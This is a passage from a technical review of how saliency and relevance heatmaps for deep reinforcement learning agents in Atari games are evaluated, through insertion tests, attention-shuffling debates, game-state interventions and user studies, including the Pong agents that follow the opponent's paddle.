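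They used insertion because deletion is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. In each of 1,000 states per game, they filled the hidden pixels with either black or random values, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. They tracked the Q-value and the advantage of the chosen action. The table gives the average areas under the insertion curves for Pac-Man, where higher is better. They tested three ways of dividing the frame for LIME, and the table shows one of them.

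| Method | Q-value, random fill | Advantage, random fill | Q-value, black fill | Advantage, black fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion sensitivity | 0.54 | −0.52 | 3.08 | 1.23 |
| Noise sensitivity | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SARFA | 0.76 | −0.74 | 0.83 | 1.70 |
| RISE | 1.10 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 0.21 |
| LIME | 0.62 | −0.36 | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| Random heatmap | 0.85 | −0.22 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Every method beat a random heatmap on both outputs with black fill, but only RISE did so for the Q-value with random fill. Occlusion sensitivity had used black patches to make its maps. When the researchers switched the patches to grey, its Q-value score with random fill rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but its results with black fill fell to roughly the level of a random heatmap. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring partly to avoid such dependence on a colour, yet it also did better with one fill than the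 other. A good score therefore mainly shows that a heatmap predicts how the agent reacts to one way of altering the screen.

The results supported the distinction between state value and advantage more strongly. SARFA had the best advantage score with black fill in every game except Breakout, where LIME did better. Huber and colleagues recommend SARFA for explaining the choice of action, and occlusion sensitivity or RISE for explaining the state value. In the maps they inspected, SARFA never marked the score display, while the other methods regularly did. This would be expected if the display affects all the Q-values about equally.

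These comparisons favour the methods somewhat, because the researchers had searched 4,918 combinations of settings for those that did well on the insertion test. The results also varied widely between states. For occlusion sensitivity in Pac-Man, the average was 3.08 and the standard deviation was 3.2.

The researchers ran the randomisation test on the same agents. Noise sensitivity depended little on the output layer's weights. Covering regions in black instead of blurring them made no real difference, but measuring the change in only the chosen action's Q-value, instead of in all the Q-values, greatly increased this dependence. This result is more useful than a ranking because it identifies which part of the method caused the problem. LIME's maps for trained and random networks had very similar edges, but probably only because the method used the same segments for both.

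The benchmark covered only methods that work without access to the network's internals, so it left out LRP. Some LRP variants did well in Binder and colleagues' blurring test, but that test can't replace the missing comparison because it used classifiers, whose outputs don't include a state value. Also, if the alignment account of z-plus maps is right, a map can do well in such tests merely by marking bright objects. An insertion test that tracked the difference between two Q-values would be a better check of whether a relevance map explains a choice.

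### How the replacement changes the verdict

A network has usually not seen images with black holes in them, so its output may fall because the image is strange and not because important information is missing. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much this matters for a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The study replaced patches with extreme black or white values or with each image's lowest intensity. It also tested attention masking, which blocks the selected patches inside the transformer so they don't affect its computation. None of the seven heatmap methods was LRP, but two used only attention weights.

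| Deletion order | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Lower scores are better here. With black patches, even the best heatmap barely beat a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all three heatmaps were clearly better than random. This gap between heatmaps and random orders matters more than the change in ranking that Poolpol and colleagues emphasise. The two leading methods were so close that their order means little, whereas someone who had tested only with black patches might have concluded that none of the heatmaps worked.

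Poolpol and colleagues list patch size among the choices that can affect such tests, but they varied only the replacement. Patch size could matter even more in a game. A patch of 15 by 15 pixels covers about 3% of an 84 by 84 frame, which is enough to hide both a ball and a nearby paddle. The test would then attribute the effect to both objects. Removing single pixels avoids this, but a network may still recognise a ball with half its pixels missing.

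The study also found that Grad-CAM's advantage depended on explaining a single class. When the researchers averaged its maps over the three classes, its score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Attention rollout, which gives one map for all classes, scored 0.413. A policy's attention heatmap is also the same for every action, so comparing it with a map of one action's Q-value partly tests whether the method targets a specific action.

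### Is attention an explanation?

Attention weights are part of the network's computation, so researchers can change them directly. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) did this in networks that classified texts, answered questions about them, or predicted whether one sentence followed from another. Most of the networks ran an LSTM over each text in both directions to produce a hidden state for every word, then combined these states using attention weights.

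For each text, Jain and Wallace (2019) kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times. The prediction often hardly changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative film review, they could move the emphasis from "waste" to "was" with no real effect on the output. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either as the reason is misleading.

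A network that detected diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. Shuffling its attention weights changed its positive predictions considerably, probably because a few words were decisive. Attention also agreed better with gradients in simpler networks that processed each word separately. For film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.65 in those networks and 0.37 in the LSTM. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM mixed information from many words into each hidden state, so a weight shown over one word applied to much of the text.

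Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a trained network computes its attention weights and can't adopt arbitrary ones. Replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, doesn't show that any network would have produced the replacements. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

They first trained networks with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets this made almost no difference. On one of them, the score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned attention. They concluded that such datasets can't settle the dispute, since the networks don't need attention to do well on them. On the diabetes dataset, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained the same network from different random starting points and found that its attention sometimes varied considerably,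 which gives a baseline for judging how unusual an alternative set of weights is.

Next, they trained whole networks to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked on all four remaining datasets with almost no loss of accuracy, although on most of them the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search. Finally, they gave sets of weights to a simpler network that processed words separately. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to use different ones. The original weights therefore held useful information about which words mattered, but this doesn't prove that the weights faithfully explained each prediction.

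Later experiments suggest that the answer depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same retraining on question answering and sentence inference but couldn't produce clearly different attention. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) changed the training objective so that the networks depended more on their attention. On one dataset, shuffling the attention weights lowered accuracy by 14 points in an ordinary network and by 66 points in one of the modified networks.

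All of this evidence comes from language tasks, but a counting argument shows that one part of the reasoning also applies to policies. Suppose an agent's attention module weights 540 cells of the screen and sums them into 200 numbers. Keeping those 200 numbers fixed and the weights' total at 1 imposes 201 equations on the 540 weights. That leaves at least 339 independent directions in which the weights can change, at least slightly, without altering what the agent does on that frame. Alternative weights therefore exist for any such agent, so their existence shows little about a particular one. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites Jain and Wallace for the similar point that a model's behaviour need not determine an internal quantity that people read as an explanation.

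Training several agents from different random starts would also show whether an attention pattern comes from the task or from one training run. This matters for claims like those about the driving agents, which were trained only once per reward. Fixing the attention weights at equal values would show whether an agent needs attention at all. In several games, Nikulin and colleagues' Free-Lunch Saliency agents scored about as well without an attention module, so attention may have been unnecessary there, though an agent trained with the module may still rely on it.

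An unchanged output needs a stricter definition for a policy than for a text classifier. Jain and Wallace allowed a classifier's prediction to move by 0.01, which hardly matters when labelling a review. In a game, a small change can reverse the order of two nearly equal actions, and the new action changes every later frame. A test for agents should count how often the action changes and check whether the score falls over whole episodes.

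### Comparing heatmaps with human gaze

Some researchers compare an agent's heatmap with recordings of where people looked while playing the same game. They turn the recorded eye positions into a map and measure its overlap or correlation with the heatmap. This procedure is objective in that anyone can repeat it, but it measures plausibility, because it doesn't test how the agent's output responds to the image.

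Human gaze also reflects the limits of human vision. People see sharply only near the centre of their vision, so they have to look from one object to another, whereas a convolutional network receives the whole frame at the same resolution. People can also keep track of an object from memory or out of the corner of an eye, so where they looked may not show what determined their move.

Huber and colleagues make the same objection to the chess experts' markings that Puri and colleagues used. Such scoring can fail for the hint-pixel agents, because a faithful heatmap that marked the hints would match human gaze less well than one that wrongly marked the ball. Other tests must establish that a heatmap is faithful before a difference between it and human gaze can show that the agent plays differently from people.

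## Experiments that change the game and watch the heatmap and the agent

A heatmap that highlights an object suggests that the agent would play differently if the object were different. Researchers can test this by changing the object in the game and watching how the agent plays. The agent's behavior doesn't depend on any heatmap method, so it provides independent evidence about what the heatmap seemed to show.

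### Editing the picture and changing the game

Perturbation maps are made by changing only the picture, often into one the game would never produce. Atrey and colleagues call this a distortion because the situation in the game stays the same. A game-state intervention instead changes a variable in the simulated world, such as the ball's position, and the game renders the new frame. The change can also last, so a researcher can watch how the agent plays over the next few hundred steps.

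Some game-state interventions change more than the researcher intended. Moving the player's character to another part of a maze, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. Atrey and colleagues call these "fat-hand" interventions, a term from causal modelling. They prefer changes that leave the concept under test intact, such as mirroring a symmetrical scene.

Game-state interventions reduce the problem of strange inputs but don't remove it, because the agent may never have seen the resulting frames in training. For example, if an agent always digs its tunnel on the right of the Breakout wall, a tunnel on the left is a valid game state that is still unfamiliar to the agent. Careful pixel editing can sometimes produce the same frames as these interventions, and Atrey and colleagues note that it could have produced all their Breakout frames.

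An experiment also needs a claim that it could contradict. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims in this form:

a set of concepts is salient ⟹ the agent has learned a representation, resulting in a behaviour

For the Breakout tunnel, the claim is that the salient bricks show the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which leads it to move the paddle to hit the ball there. Few of the 46 published claims surveyed were this explicit. This form is useful because it leads to a prediction. If the agent has learned what a tunnel is, the highlight should follow the tunnel when someone moves it.

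### Three claims about A2C agents

Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims on agents they had trained with A2C to play Breakout and Amidar. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets researchers set game variables directly. In each altered state, they drew gradient, perturbation and object-based maps. They didn't test LRP or attention heatmaps, so their results are only indirect evidence about those methods.

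In Breakout, the starting frame had a strong highlight around a tunnel. The researchers shifted the wall sideways, moving the tunnel without changing its shape. The highlight weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and in other frames they mirrored the bricks alone or the whole scene. The tunnel still didn't get the same pattern of highlighting. They concluded that the highlighting depended heavily on location, so a highlight that appears when a tunnel forms isn't evidence that the agent recognises tunnels in general.

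This result rules out the broad claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they appear, but it may still have learned to aim at a gap in one particular place, because a network can learn separate weights for separate parts of the screen. In that case, the change in the maps was accurate, and "aiming at tunnels" was the wrong description of the strategy. The experiment also measured only the highlights. Recording where the agent sent the ball after each shift would have tested the behaviour itself.

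Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The maps of the Amidar agent often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to its progress along a memorised route, which could work because the game is deterministic. The researchers altered the display in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
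- replacing it with a random number at the same intervals
- freezing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

They ran 50 games of up to 1,000 steps for each alteration. Every alteration changed how many points the agent collected, by varying amounts and usually because the agent died early. The salience of the score display, however, changed little from the unaltered game. The researchers then compared how far reward and salience departed from the unaltered game at each step. The correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 for object-based maps, so even the strongest accounted for less than 8% of the variation. They ranged from −0.10 to −0.02 for perturbation maps, and those reported for gradient maps were between 0.26 and 0.29.

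The paper describes all but one of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but its table shows that all are significant except the one for the frozen score. This discrepancy matters little, because the p-values appear to treat successive steps of a game as independent, which they aren't. Some of the correlation may also come from how the researchers handled early deaths. After a death, they set salience to zero and held the reward at its last value, so both departed from the unaltered game at the same moment.

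The Amidar result counts less against heatmaps than it first appears to. The maps marked the score display as important, and altering it did harm the agent's play, although the score has no direct effect on the maze or the enemies. The maps could not show how the agent used the number. Salience can stay the same while play gets worse, because a network can depend equally on a display that reads 40 and one that reads 3,000 but respond to them very differently.

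For the last claim, the researchers had noticed that enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were near the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to detect nearby enemies and avoid them. They first measured distance and salience over 1,000 frames of ordinary play and found no consistent relationship in the object-based maps. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. The correlations between distance and object-map salience were practically zero (−0.063 to 0.039).

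In the perturbation maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer during ordinary play, with correlations between salience and distance of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a significant relationship, and it was weak (−0.126). Something else that varies with distance during ordinary play, such as the part of the maze the player is in, may have produced most of the original pattern. But the other four enemies were salient less often, which left fewer test cases, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

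### Adding up relevance by object

Beylier and colleagues also changed games to check heatmaps, but they used LRP and reached a much more favourable conclusion. They averaged the relevance each object received over a fixed set of 50 inputs, rather than interpreting individual maps, and repeated the calculation throughout training.

As described earlier, their method makes a separate map for each of the most relevant neurons in the last hidden layer. If Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k and Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the relevance of pixel p in that neuron's map, an object's score on one input is

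Σₖ Rₖ · Σₚ Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾

where p runs over the object's pixels. Suppose one neuron holds 6 units of relevance and puts half of its map on the ball, while another holds 4 units and puts a quarter of its map there. The ball then gets 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 4 of the 10 units. Averaging over the 50 inputs gives what the researchers call the agent's profile.

The inputs came from games played by trained and untrained A2C agents, and each input had to show every object without overlaps. Every agent was given the same inputs, so a difference between two profiles can't come from the agents having reached different parts of the game. In Breakout, the researchers also collected fresh inputs at each measurement, and the final profiles were similar.

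Someone must first list the objects to count. The computer then labels the pixels, taking moving objects' positions from the game's memory and using fixed positions for the rest. The profile therefore can't show that an agent relies on something missing from the list. It also can't show reliance on relationships such as the distance between two objects.

### Breakout bricks in a different colour

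Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. In Breakout, relevance soon shifted from the bricks and displayed score to the ball and paddle in all of the agents, before their scores improved much. An earlier LRP study of Breakout had found a similar early shift in DQN agents. But DQN and QR-DQN agents ended with about 60% of the relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. Skill alone doesn't explain the difference, because QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored about 400 points, while DQN scored about 200.

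The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks, which doesn't alter the rules or the positions of any objects. They measured the effect as the change in score divided by the normal score, so −1 means the agent scored nothing. DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1 during training, while A2C and PPO agents stayed near zero. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

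That control makes it unlikely that just any change of colour would have ruined the DQN agents' play. Recolouring the bricks made these agents fail, which also suggests that the relevance on the bricks didn't come only from the state value, since a contribution that raised every Q-value equally would not have affected play.

With only four algorithms, however, the link between relevance and fragility could be a coincidence. DQN and QR-DQN differ from A2C and PPO in many ways, any of which might make agents fragile. Beylier and colleagues therefore tested one difference by varying the size of the replay memory that DQN and QR-DQN learn from, between 100 and 1 million moments. Larger memories raised the share of relevance on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small memories also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was less clear for QR-DQN, and each setting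 had only three agents, but this is better evidence than the comparison between algorithms.

The results for the A2C and PPO agents are harder to interpret. About a fifth of their relevance was on the bricks, yet recolouring the bricks did not hurt their performance. The agents may have used the bricks' positions regardless of colour, or the bricks may have mattered mainly to the state value, since the critic shares the hidden layer from which the maps start.

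### Two balls and moving buttons

Beylier and colleagues also built their own version of Pong, with a second ball in some variants. In one variant, only the first ball affected the reward, and A2C agents put more relevance on that ball. In another, the agent also gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it, and A2C agents put more relevance on the second ball.

The researchers then gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents usually went for the ball that had received more relevance. When only the first ball mattered, the second still received some relevance and the agents sometimes went for it, although the reward gave them no reason to. This remaining interest in the second ball is the most informative result, because anyone who knew the rewards could have predicted the main preference without a heatmap.

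A possible reason is that the agents had trouble telling the two balls apart. One was light grey and the other yellow, but the program converted each frame to greyscale before the network received it. By the usual conversion formula, the grey ball has a brightness of 236 out of 255 and the yellow one about 226. This similarity also weakens a control in which the researchers trained new agents with the colours swapped and found the same preferences, since the swap would have changed the network's input very little.

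In another experiment, PPO agents controlled the simulated human arm and had to press whichever of four buttons matched a coloured display. They received camera images and proprioception, which is information about the arm's own joints and muscles. When the buttons stayed in fixed places, proprioception received more relevance than vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned where to move the arm without needing to look at the buttons.

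Ten more agents, trained on a version in which the buttons shifted by 10 centimetres at random, put significantly more relevance on the buttons (p = 0.009), as one would expect if they had to look for them. But they scored far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the agents with fixed buttons. Unlike those agents, they mostly had not learned the task, so the extra relevance might be a sign of unfinished learning. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed buttons and count how often the arm pressed the old positions.

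### The same results with other heatmaps

The researchers repeated much of this work with gradients, SmoothGrad and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The main Breakout result held, with DQN and QR-DQN placing heavy weight on the bricks under every method. The preference for one ball in each version of the two-ball game also held. They repeated only the gradient analysis for the moving buttons. The average moved in the same direction, but the difference was not significant at the 1% level.

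This agreement shows that the main findings don't depend on one LRP rule. It is weaker evidence about how the agents choose actions, because the researchers applied the other methods to the activity of the last hidden layer, not to a Q-value or an action probability. The methods also gave different weights to some objects. SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did in A2C and PPO agents, and LRP gave the agent's score display less weight than the others did in the two-ball game.

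In that game, the other three methods also placed more than 60% of their importance on the background, while LRP placed more on the objects. Beylier and colleagues count this in favour of LRP. This emphasis makes the maps easier to summarise by object but not more faithful, since z-plus maps may resemble the input whatever the network has learned.

An object's size also affects its score. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball, its share of relevance rose substantially even in untrained networks, so the increase can't reflect a strategy. This makes it risky to compare the ball's share with the paddle's. Comparing the ball's share across agents that play the same game is safer, because the bias affects them all in much the same way.

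### Pong agents that follow the opponent

In Pong, heatmaps made a flawed strategy look sensible. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduced agents that people can inspect without a heatmap. A program extracts the objects from the screen and calculates relations between them, such as distances. A decision tree then uses these to choose an action. The tree for Pong mostly moved the agent's paddle according to its vertical distance from the opponent's paddle, and made little use of information about the ball.

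This works because the computer opponent follows the ball up and down with only a slight delay. Over 100,000 recorded frames of play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. An agent can therefore return the ball by copying the opponent, and nothing in training penalises this. The opponent may even be the better guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

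The researchers suspected that ordinary deep agents used the same shortcut, so they tested PPO agents with a standard convolutional network. In one version of the game, the opponent was invisible but still played. The ball stayed visible, but the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. DQN agents did similarly badly.

This had not been apparent from the heatmaps. Maps of the PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for an agent that tracks the ball and aims past its opponent. The paper calls them importance maps, but its main text doesn't name the method used to make them, so the case isn't evidence for or against LRP in particular.

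Delfosse and colleagues argue that the result casts doubt on the faithfulness of such maps, but it doesn't prove them unfaithful. The opponent's paddle was important to the agents, and the maps highlighted it. The network may also have used the ball's horizontal position to time its movements and the opponent's vertical position to decide where to go, in which case all three highlights were correct. The error came from assuming that the agent used each object for the same purpose a person would.

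*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) provides the other altered version of Pong as part of a larger set of modified Atari games. The code of the original games isn't public, so HackAtari changes the console's memory while the game runs. Finding the right memory location takes some investigation. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, and overwriting one has no effect because the game immediately restores it. In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stays where it hit the ball until the agent hits the ball back. The opponent remains visible, but its position no longer indicates where the ball is going.

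A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the score difference ranges from −21 to 21. PPO agents trained on the ordinary game averaged 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Random play averaged −20.1. PPO agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start reached 18.1, so the same kind of network can learn the altered game.

Kangaroo, another game in the set, shows why this last comparison is essential. PPO agents trained on the ordinary game scored 1,838 points, but they scored nothing once the researchers removed the monkeys and falling coconuts. Agents trained on this easier version also scored nothing. Agents in this game tend to earn their points by punching monkeys, and without monkeys they would have had to reach the top of the level to find a reward. The original agents' failure is therefore weak evidence of which objects on the screen they had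 relied on.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, raise a related objection to such tests: a lower score may only mean that the new game is harder. They therefore focused on changes that should make a game easier, and recruited more than 120 people to check whether they did. Each person practised a game, played it for 15 minutes, then played the altered version for another 15. People's scores rose in 13 of 15 games. Deep agents' scores fell in most of them, and even the most robust agent, IMPALA, lost more than half its score in 10.

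The comparison is not quite fair to the agents, because people could keep learning during those 15 minutes while the networks stayed fixed. A game that is easier for a person can also look unfamiliar to a network. Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but a fall in score could also come from a general inability to handle new pictures. The case for a shortcut is stronger in Pong, because the researchers identified the cue, explained why it worked and then removed it in two different ways.

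Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, reported something very similar to the Pong problem before the concept-bottleneck paper, which describes the problem as previously unknown. They trained small fully connected networks on their own version of Pong against an opponent that always followed the ball. The agents learned to win, but against a person, or an opponent that followed the ball only part of the time, they did no better than random play. From these results, and without using heatmaps, Neuwirth and Riley suggested that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of the ball's position.

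Greydanus and colleagues came close even earlier, when they concluded from heatmaps that their Pong agent had overfitted to its particular opponent. The later experiments make that conclusion more believable, but the heatmaps didn't point to the opponent's paddle, and the researchers didn't test the conclusion by changing the opponent.

Beylier and colleagues' two-ball game would be a good place to look for the same shortcut. The opponent always moves to the height of the first ball, so its paddle reveals both that ball's height and which of the two balls is the first. During training, relevance rose first on the balls, then on the opponent's paddle, and only later on the agent's own. When the researchers doubled the ball's size, relevance on the paddles fell during training and the agents learned faster. Neuwirth and Riley had similarly found that a larger ball produced an agent able to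 compete with a person. Both results fit the idea that agents rely on the opponent when the ball is hard to see, but Beylier and colleagues didn't hide or freeze the opponent to test it.

### Why the studies disagree

Atrey and colleagues tested whether highlights showed that an agent had learned a concept and was using it in a particular strategy. Beylier and colleagues mostly tested whether one group of agents depended on an object more than another group did. This comparative claim is easier to support because it doesn't require explaining what the agent is trying to do, and errors common to all the maps largely cancel. It can also be tested directly, since the performance of the group with more relevance on the bricks should drop more when the bricks change.

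The studies hardly conflict on the modest claim that an agent relies on what its maps highlight. Altering the Amidar score made an agent whose maps highlighted the score play worse, and hiding the Pong opponent did the same to agents whose maps highlighted the opponent. The claims that failed or lacked experimental support were about the agent's purpose, such as aiming at tunnels, watching for nearby enemies or aiming past the opponent.

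The choice of algorithm may explain part of the disagreement over Breakout. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel for an A2C agent, and A2C agents were among those that placed little relevance on the bricks and coped well when the bricks changed colour. The earlier LRP study that reported growing relevance on the tunnel used DQN agents, which depended on the bricks much more. Neither Atrey's group nor Beylier's moved the tunnel for a DQN agent, so the tunnel might stay highlighted for a DQN agent after being moved, even though it did not for the A2C agent.

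Averaging can also hide the kind of problem Atrey and colleagues found. An agent that responded strongly to gaps on the right of the wall and not at all to gaps on the left could have the same average relevance on the bricks as an agent that responded moderately to both. Recolouring all the bricks might harm the two agents equally, and only moving the gap would reveal the difference.

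## Studies of what people understand from heatmaps

Even a faithful heatmap is useful only if viewers draw the right conclusions from it. Experiments with human participants can reveal three different failures. A heatmap may leave viewers understanding the agent no better than they would from watching it play, give them a false belief about how it plays, or lead them to rely on an agent they shouldn't trust. These failures need separate measurements, because someone can misunderstand an agent's strategy and still correctly judge that it plays badly.

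### Three Pacman agents and four groups of viewers

Huber and colleagues ran the experiment most directly relevant to LRP. They showed people the same kind of LRP-argmax maps that they had put through the randomisation test. They trained three DQN agents to play Pacman, each with a different reward. The regular agent's reward was the increase in the game's score. The power-pill agent earned a reward only for eating power pills, which briefly turn the ghosts blue and edible. The fear-ghosts agent had the regular reward plus a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they knew what each agent had an incentive to do and could score people's answers against that.

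The researchers recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant watched a short video summary of each agent, built around five moments from 10,000 recorded steps of play. Two groups saw likely moments, which were drawn at random, so common situations appeared most often. The other two groups saw important moments, chosen by a program called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It picks states where the highest Q-value is far above the second highest, meaning that even the second-best action has a much lower estimated return, and skips states that closely resemble ones already in the summary.

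For each kind of summary, one group saw plain video and the other saw the same kind of video with relevance maps added in green. Each of the four groups had 33 or 34 people. Everyone first played Pacman and passed a quiz on the rules, and the groups with maps also passed a quiz on how to read them.

The participants then had two tasks. In the first, they described each agent's strategy in their own words and selected, from a list of six objects, up to three that mattered most to the agent. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones. In the second, they compared two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, with a bonus for choosing the higher scorer. The second task measures trust through people's choices, which is more informative than asking them how much they trust an agent.

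| Group | Object selection, mean score | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Likely moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Likely moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

People were better at selecting objects when they saw important moments than when they saw likely ones, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). Important moments also helped people choose the better agent, though the difference was significant only without maps (p = 0.014, against 0.180 with maps). The group that saw likely moments without maps did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

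Adding relevance maps had no significant effect on any measure. With maps, people who saw likely moments chose the better agent more often (p = 0.062), and people who saw important moments wrote somewhat better descriptions (p = 0.088). But 0.062 was the lowest p-value from nine tests of the maps' effect. If the maps did nothing and the tests were independent, the lowest of nine p-values would be 0.062 or less about 44% of the time. With about 33 people per group, the study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

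People gave better descriptions mainly by saying that the agents relied on the area around Pacman, which earned a point for every agent. The maps highlighted that area, so the result shows that people could read the maps, but not that the maps were right. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a ground truth for the agents' reasoning.

One result suggests that maps could be harmful. Among people who saw likely moments, the object-selection score fell from 1.50 to 0.73 when the video included maps. The researchers had tested only whether maps helped, and got a p-value of 0.965. The same one-sided test in the opposite direction would give about 0.035, which is stronger evidence than there is for either of the possible benefits. But nobody had predicted a harmful effect, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07, so this result may also be due to chance.

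### Scattered highlights and other misreadings

Most participants seem to have made little use of the maps. Fewer than a third of their justifications for answers about an agent's strategy mentioned the green highlights, and an even smaller share did when they chose between agents. Some said the highlights were hard to see or didn't help. Video also leaves viewers little time to connect a highlight to a move. Since LRP-argmax maps barely distinguish between actions, these maps may have contained little information about why the agent made a particular move.

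In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good when its highlights spread over different areas, because they inferred that it was considering more information. In fact, the agent had not yet learned which information mattered. One participant in the main study was unsure whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around more or one that focused on a small area.

The mistake is understandable, since a driver who keeps checking the mirrors is usually safer than one who doesn't. But it could lead people to put more trust in the less well-trained agent. Huber and colleagues don't report how many people in the pilots made this mistake. Concentrated highlights aren't a reliable sign of a good agent either, because the concentration also depends on the propagation rule.

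Expertise may help people use heatmaps. In the study, 19 participants had taken a course in AI or did research on it, and 17 of them completed the comparison task properly. Those with maps chose the better agent in 9 of 12 comparisons after seeing likely moments and in 10 of 12 after seeing important ones. Those who saw important moments without maps chose the better agent in 8 of 15. Huber and colleagues suggest that raw heatmaps may be better suited to debugging than to ordinary users. That is plausible, but these groups had only four or five people each, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis. Experts also over-interpret heatmaps, since the untested claims that Atrey and colleagues collected all came from research papers.

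The maps didn't help participants identify the agents' goals, and the researchers took this as a sign that the agents weren't relying directly on objects such as power pills. That conclusion is doubtful, because the participants mostly didn't mention the maps in their answers and could have missed such a pattern even if it was there.

### Spotting an agent that reads planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues got a more encouraging result with the agents they had trained on frames containing hint pixels. They showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, one that used the hints and a control that had received only random hints. The students watched the plain videos first, then the same videos with heatmaps made by blurring, and answered the same questions each time. The table shows which agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

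| Answer | Plain video | Video with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hint-pixel agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The students also said what visual information each agent mainly used. After seeing the plain videos, 67.7% said that the hint-pixel agent used the ball, but after seeing the heatmaps, 67.7% correctly said that it used the hints.

The percentages correspond to 21 students who named the hints and 18 who correctly chose the control agent as more robust, so at least three noticed the hints without making the right choice. Eight students chose the hint-pixel agent, and five couldn't tell.

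The study had no group that watched the plain videos twice, so some students may have changed their answers because they had more time to think, or because being asked again made them think their first answer was wrong. But the heatmaps are the more likely cause, because students generally wrote that they had switched after seeing that one agent relied on "the green dots".

This task was much easier than the Pacman one. A viewer only had to notice that the heatmap highlighted hints that had no role in the game. In Pacman, the viewer had to work out how the agent used each highlighted object over many moves. Many real flaws, such as the Pong agents following their opponent's paddle, are also harder to notice than planted hints.

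### Predicting what the agent will do

If people understand an agent, they should be able to predict its actions. Iyer and colleagues tested whether their object-based heatmaps helped 40 people predict the moves of a Ms. Pac-Man agent. Participants watched clips that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw three screenshots from the clip, while the other half saw heatmaps of the same three frames. The heatmap group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

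The heatmaps replaced the screenshots instead of being added to them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a heatmap. The heatmap group couldn't see the walls or clearly identify the objects, and the information in the heatmaps may have made up for the missing detail.

One of the ten clips shows how a heatmap can correct a viewer's assumptions. Pacman could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. In the heatmap group, 60% correctly predicted down. The heatmap group also did significantly better on one other clip, but the screenshot group did better on a third. With ten clips, a few such differences could easily arise by chance, although an overall test found that the effect of heatmaps varied between clips (p = 0.005).

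The participants also had trouble with a simpler task. They watched a clip, saw three heatmaps and judged whether the heatmaps came from that clip or from another one with Pacman in the same area. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the task to 65.5% in the second, so practice seems to help.

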